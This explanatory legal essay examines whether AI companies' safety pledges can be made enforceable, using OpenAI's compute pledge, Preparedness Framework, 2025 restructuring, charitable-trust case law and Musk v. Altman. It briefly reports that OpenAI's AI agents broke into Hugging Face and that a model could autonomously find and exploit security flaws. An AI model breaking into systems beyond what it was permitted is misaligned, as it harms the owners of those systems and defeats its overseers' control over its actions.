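# Making AI Companies' Safety Commitments Enforceable Through Charitable Trust Law and Restructuring Conditions

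## What AI companies have promised and what would make a promise enforceable

A safety commitment is a company's promise about how it will develop, test, secure or release AI systems. The companies that build the most capable models have made many since 2023. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to set aside computing power for safety research and, in a few cases, to stop work on a model that turns out to be too dangerous. If a company breaks such a promise, people outside it can usually only complain.

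Lawyers, campaigners and some state officials have looked for ways to make AI companies' safety promises enforceable. OpenAI has drawn much of their attention because it began as a charity, and the law restricts what a charity's directors may do with its property. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their powers over charities to obtain safety conditions from the company as it reorganized. Other companies have tried trusts and special classes of shares, and legislators have begun to write some promises into law. How firmly these measures bind a company, particularly after its owners or structure change, depends a good deal on what it promised and to whom.

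### Pledges, commitments to governments and safety frameworks

A public pledge is an announcement to the world at large. The best-documented one concerns compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend). The team had four years to work out how people could control systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI promised that during those years it would put 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" into the problem.

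The pledge was loosely worded. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at a share of whatever OpenAI had in July 2023, so if its supply of chips later grew tenfold, the pledge would come to 2% of the new total. OpenAI set no schedule for providing the chips within the four years. It described the new team as its chief bet but expected other teams to contribute, so the team had no clear claim to the whole amount.

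In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. One said nobody told the team how to calculate the figure, which might have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the final year. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike publicly complained of "struggling for compute" when he resigned, so the shortage is hard to doubt. It is less clear that OpenAI broke the pledge, because the pledge set no schedule and its four years don't end until July 2027.

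Five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honor the promise and, if not, what share of its compute it was giving to safety; the Office of Senator Schatz published the letter. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep allocating 20% to safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote, in a post reproduced by NDTV, that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI maintained that it had always meant this, but in July 2023 it had described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. On Altman's reading, that existing work could count toward the 20%, and no outsider had any right to object.

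A commitment to a government at least has a named recipient. On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would put new models through internal and external security testing before release. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. Both sets of commitments were voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking them. The White House "largely relied on voluntary commitments" because Congress had passed no new laws, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required companies to share test results for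 the most powerful models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) covers three areas of ability that could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI tests each new model in these areas and assigns it a level, and higher levels call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that its model Astra had become the first to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then had to add safeguards under its own rules.

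Such a framework is far more specific than the compute pledge, but the company that wrote it can rewrite it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the April 2025 revision as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) pointed out that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new text better organized but found that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

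OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework again in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewrite came as Astra approached the critical cyber threshold, and after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI was loosening the framework. The company was also adding monitoring that required about 20% more compute, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the same day that it had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. But these measures were voluntary, and OpenAI could reverse course later, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it withdrew an earlier promise to pause.

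Some of what companies put in their frameworks is now required by statute. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, that explains how its practices line up with a California transparency law and a European code of practice. The company noted there that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond what the law requires, so the law still does not make those practices enforceable.

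### Why a bare pledge binds nobody

An American court will normally enforce a promise as a contract if the parties agreed on reasonably definite terms and each gave something in exchange, which lawyers call "consideration". The public gave nothing in exchange for OpenAI's 20% pledge, so there was no contract.

At the time, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements about criticizing the company. According to Kahn, they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign or later criticized OpenAI. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity, and it later dropped the terms. Courts might have refused to enforce parts of the agreements anyway. But in these agreements, where OpenAI was receiving the promise, its lawyers included what the compute pledge lacked: named parties, an exchange of something of value, a fairly clear rule, and a stated consequence for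 breaking it.

Promissory estoppel makes an exception for people who reasonably rely on a promise and suffer for it. It could conceivably apply here, because the Superalignment announcement was also a job advertisement, and a researcher might have given up a better-paid post because of the promised compute. That researcher would have to show that the promise was clear enough to rely on, which would be hard when people close to the team could not say what it meant. A court that accepted the claim would most likely award the lost salary, and would be unlikely to order OpenAI to provide the compute.

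Everyone else has a weaker case, because a safety pledge is meant to benefit humanity and singles out nobody. Even when a company signs a contract with a government, courts are reluctant to let members of the public sue on it unless the contract clearly gives them that right. Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the injured party in the position they would have been in if the promise had been kept. If OpenAI gave its alignment researchers too little compute, the loss was perhaps a slightly higher chance of disaster, spread over the whole population, and a judge has no way to put a dollar value on that. The same difficulty affects standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, because federal courts require a concrete injury to the person suing.

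Finally, a company that has made a promise to nobody in particular can change it without anyone's consent. This freedom has some value. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially", and forcing it to spend a fixed amount of compute on a failed line of research would protect no one. Companies that feared lawsuits might also promise less, or do so more vaguely. These concerns support taking care over which promises become binding and who may release a company from them more strongly than they support letting the company release itself whenever it likes.

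### Four questions to ask of any mechanism

A legal mechanism adds much to a pledge only if it does reasonably well on four questions: what duty exists, who can sue, what a court can order, and whether the duty survives a change of owner or structure.

The duty has to be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken it. A judge could apply "do not release a model that this committee has told you to hold back" but not "take safety seriously." Even a definite duty does little if the only person entitled to enforce it is the one who owes it, or a public official reluctant to do so. The remedy also matters, because money is a poor substitute for most safety measures. An outsider would want an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, before the company releases a dangerous model, since an injunction may be useless afterwards.

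People tend to forget to ask whether a promise would survive a sale or restructuring until a deal is proposed. Ordinary contracts bind those who sign them, and a company that buys another's assets does not automatically take on all of its promises. Directors can merge a company, list it on a stock exchange or move its valuable parts into a new one. OpenAI has already changed its structure more than once, and in the process it dropped a promise about who would profit from its success.

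### How OpenAI changed its structure

A nonprofit corporation can own property, employ people and control ordinary businesses, but it has no shareholders and may not pay out profits to the people who run it. If it is a charity, as OpenAI's nonprofit is, its directors must use its property for its stated charitable purpose, under rules that descend from the law of charitable trusts. Because a charity has no shareholders to oversee its directors, the state attorney general does so. The attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and is elected by voters in both California and Delaware. A public benefit corporation, by contrast, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must balance against the shareholders' financial interests.

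OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely and for humanity's benefit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Elon Musk, a co-founder, put in $38 million in the early years, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

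In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. Unusually, investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and everything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, who wrote that if OpenAI succeeded on a grand scale, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". This was a promise too, and a stronger one than a blog post, because OpenAI had written it into the investment terms.

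The nonprofit's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but the one time it seriously used its power over the business, the dismissal did not last. In November 2023 it removed Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, a director at the time of the dismissal, testified in 2026 that the reasons included his "resistance of board oversight" (Click2Houston, 2026). Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer at the time, also gave evidence that Altman had told her, falsely in her view, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). But the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever and several other directors who had voted against him left the board.

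In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, arguing that it needed a conventional structure to raise enough capital. Obsolete reported that OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had stayed away because of the nonprofit's role. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubted this, since a cap on returns of 100 times the original investment would hardly deter investors. After months of opposition, and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware investigating, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control but that the caps on profit would be removed.

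The company completed this recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, formerly OpenAI, Inc., became the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC (the PBC). The Foundation received about 26% of the PBC, then worth $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, worth $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares. The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan, on conditions that include letting only the Foundation appoint and remove the PBC's directors.

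Whether this was a good exchange for the Foundation depends on how well OpenAI does, because the caps would have mattered only if the company became enormously valuable. Obsolete works through a case in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have kept less than 1% of that, and most of the rest would have gone to the nonprofit. A 26% stake in the same company would be worth about $8 trillion, before any shares from the warrant, which is much less than the nonprofit would have received under the caps.

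OpenAI has also changed how it describes its purpose. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that the company dropped the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured. A mission statement is a public description that an organization can reword as easily as a pledge. But the directors of a charity owe legal duties to the purpose in its certificate of incorporation, which for the Foundation is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

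## How a charity's stated purpose binds its assets and directors

A charity set up as a corporation must state its purpose in the founding document it files with a state, which is called a certificate of incorporation in Delaware and articles of incorporation in California. That purpose limits what the directors may do with everything the charity owns. The purpose clause hardly matters in an ordinary business, because the company may do almost anything lawful.

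OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware in December 2015. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's registry of charities, includes a copy. OpenAI set out a charitable purpose in the third article and ruled out "the private gain of any person". It declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to that purpose in the fifth article. If OpenAI closed, any assets left after it paid its debts would go to another charity or to a government for public use.

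Clauses like these create a legal duty because a charity's directors control its property without owning it. They owe loyalty to the charity's purpose, much as the directors of an ordinary company owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If they spend the property on something outside the purpose, or let someone take it for private benefit, they have diverted it and breached their duty, even if the new use is admirable. Because the dedication is irrevocable, they also can't escape it by turning the charity into a business and keeping the proceeds.

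Lawyers often call this general dedication a charitable trust, but they also use that term for a donor's trust, which arises when someone gives a charity property on express conditions. If a donor leaves a university money to be spent only on cancer research, for example, the university holds the money in trust on those terms, which may be much stricter than its own general purpose. A donor's trust covers only the property given on those conditions, and someone has to prove what the conditions were, while the general dedication covers everything the charity owns, whatever its donors said. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI raised the question of whether his donations had created a donor's trust, and a court could reject that claim without deciding anything about the general dedication.

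### California and the Queen of Angels Hospital

In California, a corporation organized solely for charity holds all its assets in charitable trust, even if the donors never mentioned a purpose. The state Supreme Court set out this general rule in 1953 in *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*, a property-tax dispute about a home for the elderly.

In 1977 a California appeal court applied the rule to the Queen of Angels Hospital, a charity that had operated in Los Angeles since 1927 and had close ties to an order of Franciscan nuns. In 1971 it was short of money, and its board leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years. The rent was at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million later. The board planned to spend much of it on free clinics for poor people in other parts of the city, but the state's attorney general objected that a clinic is not a hospital.

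Kaus, in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, agreed. He noted that the corporation's articles began with running a hospital and never mentioned clinics. They also directed hospital revenue to improving the hospital or expanding its charitable work, which implied that the hospital would continue. The corporation had run one for 44 years, described itself as a hospital to the tax authorities, and raised money from the public for one. Kaus was willing to assume that the clinics were just as worthy a cause. But he concluded that the corporation could keep its assets only if it kept running a hospital, and that otherwise they would go to the successors named in its articles.

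He relied on a 1964 decision of the state's supreme court about a college of osteopathy. The college's trustees had deleted the word "osteopathic" from its purposes so that it could become a conventional medical school. The court ruled that a suit to stop the change could go ahead, even though nobody suggested that conventional medicine was a less desirable cause.

Kaus also considered a more straightforward diversion of the hospital's money. The nuns' order had claimed $16 million from the hospital for the sisters' past work, and the board settled by promising $200 a month for every sister over 70, including those who had never worked there. The order had made its claim in good faith, but it had already received everything it asked for when the sisters did the work, and the court held the settlement invalid.

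*Queen of Angels* is a useful but limited precedent for holding a charity to its purpose. Kaus didn't object to the hospital's spending some of its money on clinics, only to its giving up the hospital altogether. The articles also described an activity, running a hospital, so a judge needed no special expertise to see whether the corporation was still doing it. OpenAI's mission instead describes a result, which a board could pursue in many ways.

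### Delaware's corporate approach

Delaware's courts start from corporate law. In *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*, Wolcott (1963) considered a family foundation whose quarreling members had agreed in principle to split it. The board gave about 55% of the foundation's assets, some $25 million, to a new foundation with the same purposes. An adopted daughter of the founder objected that trustees may not hand control of their funds to others. Wolcott answered that the directors were not trustees in the technical sense. Unless the donor attaches express conditions, a charitable corporation owns a gift outright and must use it for its corporate purposes. The foundation existed to promote "the well-being of mankind and the alleviation of human suffering", which gave the board very wide discretion, and the grant fell within it.

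In *Oberly v. Kirby*, decided in 1991, Delaware's attorney general tried to hold the directors of a charitable corporation to trust law. The F.M. Kirby Foundation had exchanged its large holding in a company called Alleghany for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors held Alleghany stock, and one of them, Fred Kirby, chaired the company. Trust law almost forbids this kind of self-dealing, but corporate law permits it if independent directors approve or if the interested directors can prove to a court that the deal was fair. Walsh (1991) applied corporate principles, reasoning that a founder who chooses a corporation over a trust has chosen the more flexible rules, and found the exchange fair.

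OpenAI's critics often quote *Oberly* because Walsh also wrote that those who control a charity owe a special duty to its goals and its property. Actions that pose a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals are *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's powers. But just before this, he wrote that courts cannot second-guess the wisdom of "facially valid decisions" by a charity's directors, and the attorney general lost on every claim. One strong claim was that Kirby had been the only member for eleven years, though the certificate called for at least three. Walsh agreed that this violated the certificate but gave no remedy, because Kirby had by then filled the vacancies with his wife and children.

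Both states forbid directors to use charitable property outside the stated purpose. They differ more over evidence and self-dealing. If the purpose clause can reasonably be read in more than one way, a California court will look at how the charity has behaved and what it has told the public. A Delaware court looks beyond the certificate only if the wording is ambiguous. In *Oberly*, the founder's son had written a letter saying he hoped the family would keep managing the foundation, but Walsh gave it no legal weight.

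### Which state's law governs OpenAI

OpenAI is a Delaware corporation that operates in California. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations among a corporation, its directors and its members, so that directors don't face conflicting rules from several states. A California judge who followed the doctrine would use Delaware's standards to decide whether OpenAI's directors had been disloyal to the mission.

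It is less clear that the doctrine covers the protection of charitable property. California requires charities that hold charitable assets or do business there to register with its attorney general, wherever they incorporated. OpenAI registered in August 2017, although the form called for registration within thirty days of receiving assets and OpenAI said it first received them in January 2016. A California statute makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts in the state and protecting their assets. When asked about its inquiry into OpenAI, the attorney general's office told The Markup (2025) that it was committed to protecting such assets "for their intended purpose".

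A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations wanted California to go further. Its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 9 April, alleged that OpenAI had let its charitable assets be used for private profit, and disputed that the internal affairs doctrine applied. OpenAI's lawyers replied on 15 May in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They declined to argue about the doctrine because, they said, the company was cooperating with both attorneys general.

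That cooperation let everyone postpone the question. It would become pressing if Delaware's attorney general were satisfied with OpenAI's conduct and California's were not. California would then have a good argument that it could investigate and sue over assets within its borders, but it would have a harder time holding the directors to a stricter standard of conduct than Delaware's.

### How a charity can change its purpose

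When a charitable purpose becomes impossible, such as caring for patients with a disease that no longer exists, courts use a doctrine called *cy pres*, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", to redirect the property to a similar purpose. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 35, Part IV, Title 12* requires the state's Court of Chancery to redirect a charitable trust whose purpose "becomes indefinite or impossible or impractical of fulfillment", unless the trust's own terms provide otherwise. A related doctrine, deviation, lets courts change how a trust pursues its purpose without changing the purpose itself. For instance, a court might let trustees sell land that the donor told them to keep if circumstances the donor did not foresee would otherwise defeat the purpose. Neither doctrine lets trustees switch to another cause just because they prefer it.

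OpenAI would have struggled to justify *cy pres*, because its purpose has not become impossible. Its difficulty was funding that purpose. According to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general, OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, while its lawyers put the cost of developing its GPT-3 technology alone in the billions. A trustee with that problem might have asked a court for permission to deviate from the trust's terms. OpenAI's board instead created the for-profit company in 2019 on its own authority, announced it publicly and reported it to California's attorney general.

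A nonprofit corporation can also amend its own founding document, which the trustees of a charitable trust usually can't do. Under the bylaws that OpenAI sent to California in 2017, the directors were the corporation's only members, and the members voted on amendments. In the original certificate, OpenAI's specific purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and it promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In an amended certificate from April 2020, the purpose is OpenAI's present mission.

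Amending a charity's purpose does not necessarily release the assets it already holds from the old one. The California decision about the osteopathic college suggests that those assets stay bound, and OpenAI had declared its assets irrevocably dedicated to the purposes in its original certificate. Someone could argue that donations from before 2020 remain tied to the older wording, including its promise about open source. But a diversion would be difficult to prove, because the two purposes overlap heavily and the promise's qualifier, "when applicable," is so loose.

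### Which version of the mission counts

OpenAI has also described its mission every year in Form 990, the tax return that American charities file. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares these returns year by year. The table shows the main changes alongside the two versions of the certificate.

| Document | Relevant wording |
|---|---|
| Certificate, 2015 | Fund the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology |
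| Tax returns for 2016 to 2020 | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| Amended certificate, April 2020 | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
| Tax return for 2021 | Build AI that "benefits humanity"; "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| Tax returns for 2022 and 2023 | Build AI that "safely benefits humanity"; the 2021 wording on safe AI stays |
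| Tax return for 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

Willison found that OpenAI first used the word "safely" in its tax return for 2022, though earlier returns referred to "safe" AI. The return for 2024, released in November 2025, has neither word. Gioino reported that "safely" had been in every return before that one, which conflicts with Willison's finding.

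The certificate is the text with legal force, and it already had the "all of humanity" wording in 2020. The directors' duty therefore did not change when "safely" appeared in a tax return two years later or when the word disappeared.

The returns still have some legal uses. Willison pointed out that tax authorities can use the mission field to judge whether an organization deserves its exemption. Courts can also treat such statements as evidence. Sullivan (1967) did so in *Lynch v. Spilman*, a case about a California club called Medicine Lodge. The club had bought about thirty acres for $4,000 and eventually dissolved, leaving land worth over $300,000 to its few remaining members. Its articles mixed service to boys with social activities for members, so the court considered what the club had told tax officials and donors. Sullivan thought this evidence was relevant but not decisive, and left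 the question for trial. He wrote that exclusively charitable articles would have settled the matter by themselves.

OpenAI's certificate is exclusively charitable, which is enough to show that its assets are dedicated to charity. In California, its tax returns might help a judge decide what "benefits" means. OpenAI said in those returns for eight years that it was trying to bring about safe AI, which is fair evidence that it understood benefit to include safety. Shortening the ninth return doesn't erase that evidence. A Delaware judge would consider the returns only after finding the certificate ambiguous.

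Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, was the first to notice the deletion. Gioino quotes his warning that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. Keeping the word would have helped a little, but a judge would still have had to decide what level of safety it required.

### Whether the mission requires nonprofit control

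*Not for Private Gain* appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. *Not for Private Gain* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make sure that AGI went well for everyone, and that building AGI was one way of doing that, never the purpose itself. It quoted Brockman as saying in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

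The signatories reasoned that control of the company was the nonprofit's most valuable asset. The nonprofit's directors had to put humanity first even if nobody ever made a profit, and the attorneys general could enforce that duty. If control passed to a public benefit corporation, the new directors would have to weigh investors' interests, and the public would have no enforceable claim on them. The signatories also cited Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, which listed nonprofit control among the safeguards that kept OpenAI focused on its mission.

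The signatories argued that no price could make up for the nonprofit losing control, because it could not use the money to buy similar influence elsewhere. OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit fund work in health care, education and science. The signatories compared this to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

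They were probably right about the law on this last point. The proposal closely resembles the Queen of Angels lease, in which a hospital charity gave up its main work for a steady income and planned to spend the money on a different good cause. The hospital's plan failed even though the price was fair.

Their broader claim, that the mission *requires* nonprofit control, is harder to sustain. The word "ensure" doesn't specify a method, and the passage they quote from the certificate doesn't mention control. OpenAI describes its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, as a guide to carrying out the mission, and the Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to achieve the outcome. The signatories used this flexibility to argue that OpenAI did not need to be the first to build AGI, but a board could also use it to argue that it did not need to control whichever company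 was first. In California, what OpenAI said and did over the years might narrow the board's choices. In Delaware, the signatories would have to show that giving up control threatened the mission so plainly that no court could treat the decision as a matter of judgment. They had a respectable case for that because OpenAI itself had said so much about the importance of control, but they were not certain to succeed.

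OpenAI's letter of 15 May answered the coalition's petition and did not address *Not for Private Gain* directly. Because the company had already announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, its lawyers could say that the petition attacked a plan that no longer existed. They referred to a "purported" charitable trust and said that the courts were still considering whether Musk's donations had created one. Their main argument was that, even if all of the nonprofit's assets were in charitable trust, those assets consisted mainly of its financial stake in the for-profit company, which nobody had diverted. The nonprofit had transferred other assets to the company in 2019 in exchange for equity that matched an independent valuation.

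The lawyers distinguished *Lynch v. Spilman* and a similar case on the ground that the members in those disputes had allegedly received a charity's property for nothing. That distinction is fair, but they did not discuss *Queen of Angels*, where the charity could not abandon its purpose even in return for substantial rent. A valuation can establish that a charity received fair value, but not that the exchange served its purpose. The lawyers also left control out of their account of the nonprofit's main assets, although the signatories of the open letter cared about control most.

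OpenAI has been compared to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, whose nonprofit foundation also controls a for-profit company. The comparison shows that the arrangement is lawful in principle. But the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, so there are no outside investors whose interests conflict with the mission.

Keeping the nonprofit in control answered the most serious objection to the December 2024 plan but did not satisfy the letter's organizers. In a follow-up, Not for Private Gain argued that a controlling shareholder has much less power than the nonprofit board had when it managed the business directly. The attorneys general supervise only the nonprofit's board, so they can't require anything the board has no power to do.

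### From "benefits all of humanity" to delaying a model

Suppose OpenAI's tests show that a new model could do serious harm and that its safeguards are unfinished. The PBC wants to release it anyway because a competitor is about to release its own. The Foundation's directors could stop the release but choose not to. An attorney general who thought this a breach of duty would have to show that the mission obliged the directors to delay this particular model.

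The directors could argue that the mission concerns AGI and that this model falls short of it. This defense is rather weak, because a charity that waits until AGI exists can do little to ensure that it benefits humanity. They would do better to argue that releasing the model serves the mission. Millions of people would benefit from it, the revenue would pay for safety research, and a delay might let a less careful company take the lead. OpenAI has long maintained that it must stay at the forefront of AI to influence how the technology develops. A judge may find these reasons convenient, but they aren't absurd, and a court has no good way to weigh a large benefit to many people against a small chance of catastrophe for everyone.

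Delaware's precedents favor the directors here. *Denckla* shows how much discretion a purpose like "the well-being of mankind" leaves to a board. Such broad purposes are not unusual. The medical charity in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, for example, existed for "the improvement of the lot of mankind". OpenAI's mission is narrower because it concerns one technology. If the Foundation sold its shares and spent everything on malaria nets, a judge could see that it had abandoned its purpose, but releasing a model three months too early would be much harder to describe as abandonment.

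An attorney general would do better to focus on how the directors reached their decision. If they never read the test results, or if their records covered only revenue, they could hardly claim to have exercised judgment on behalf of the mission. If some of them stood to profit from the release, a court might examine the decision more closely, as Walsh did with the Kirby Foundation's share exchange. And if the company's own experts had warned in writing of a specific and severe danger, the threat would start to look "palpable and identifiable". But directors who read the warnings, had no personal stake and recorded sensible reasons for going ahead would probably win, even if their decision was wrong.

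The ban on private gain is easier to enforce than the mission, because a court can trace money. In *Queen of Angels*, the judges readily rejected pensions for nuns who had never worked at the hospital. Charity law therefore tends to be better at protecting a charity's wealth than at controlling what its subsidiary builds.

A more specific document could help close the gap. In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Its Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to test results. If the Foundation's directors adopted rules like these as their own account of what the mission requires and then ignored them, an attorney general could show a judge which rules they had broken. The directors could still revise the rules first, unless they had promised someone with the power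 to object that they would not. California and Delaware obtained such promises in October 2025.

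## Who can sue to enforce a charitable purpose, and what Musk v. Altman decided

If the Foundation's directors neglected the mission, almost none of the people it exists to benefit could take them to court. The law leaves enforcement mainly to the attorney general, but it also lets a few others with a close connection to the charity sue. Elon Musk sued OpenAI on that basis. His case went to trial in the spring of 2026 and produced a detailed ruling on who may sue, but the court dismissed his claims because he brought them too late.

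### Who may sue

An attorney general may sue a charity without having lost anything, because the office acts for the public. Until 1964, nobody else in California could enforce a charitable trust. There are sensible reasons to limit who can sue. A charity that anyone could sue might spend its donations fighting people who disliked its choices, and courts hearing separate suits might give it conflicting orders. An official who acts for the whole public can also settle a dispute more or less permanently. OpenAI had more reason to make concessions to California and Delaware in 2025 because so few others could reopen the matter.

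In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the 1964 case about the college that dropped the word "osteopathic" from its purposes, California's Supreme Court widened the group that can sue by allowing a minority of the college's trustees to sue the majority. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case in federal court in Oakland, discussed the decision in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. She explained that the *Holt* court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation" but was mainly worried about suits from the general public. Trustees are few and already responsible for running the charity. The court also recognized that leaving all enforcement to the attorney general was impractical.

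California's Corporations Code now lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust. The list includes the charity's officers and directors, the attorney general, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets or a right to get them back.

A dissenting director of the Foundation would be the best-placed private plaintiff against OpenAI. Directors can see internal test results, and they don't have to show that they gave the charity money. But a director who falls out with the rest of the board may not stay on it for long. In 2023, California's Supreme Court held in *Turner v. Victoria* that a director who has already sued can continue the case after losing the seat. But that would not help a director who leaves before suing. The directors who left OpenAI's board after trying to remove Sam Altman in 2023 had not sued, so they have probably lost the chance.

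Donors have a weaker position, though the rule has shifted in their favor. The Restatements of Trusts summarize American trust law and are not binding, but judges often follow them. Under the second Restatement, from 1959, a settlor (the person who creates a trust) could not sue to enforce a charitable trust. Under the third, in a volume from 2012, a settlor can. A California appeal court had already let a donor sue in 2005, in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. The donor had funded a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery to support basic research, on the condition that the money would go to another medical school if the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) did not comply with the terms. UCLA accepted the gift but failed to appoint anyone qualified. The court held that the attorney general's power to sue did not take away the donor's. Such a donor can enforce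 only the conditions of that gift, not the general dedication of the charity's other assets.

A private person, called a relator, can also sue on the state's behalf, but only with the attorney general's permission. The relator usually pays for the case while the attorney general keeps control of it. This is useful when an attorney general thinks a claim is worth bringing but lacks the staff to pursue it.

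Everyone else needs a "special interest" in the charity to sue. Courts sometimes find one in a small group that depends on the charity, such as the residents of a particular home for the elderly. The Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, so no one has a more special interest in it than anyone else. Shareholders in the PBC have rights under corporate law, but their shares don't entitle them to enforce the Foundation's charitable purpose.

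If the attorney general does nothing, the public usually has no way to take the charity to court. Judges are very reluctant to order a prosecutor or attorney general to bring a case. Voters can replace the attorney general at the next election, but few will base their vote on how charities are supervised. An attorney general may also have good reasons not to sue, such as weak evidence or a negotiated settlement that may achieve more than a lawsuit. Outsiders can't easily tell these reasons from neglect.

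### The refusal of an injunction in March 2025

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, after filing a case in state court that February. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman had obtained his donations by promising a charity that would put people before profit, and had then built a business for themselves. By November his complaint contained 26 claims, some under competition law, and the defendants included Microsoft.

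Musk also named Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, as a defendant because Bonta had not responded to requests to join the case as a plaintiff. In February 2025 Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from the case, partly because the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution generally protects states from suits in federal court, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

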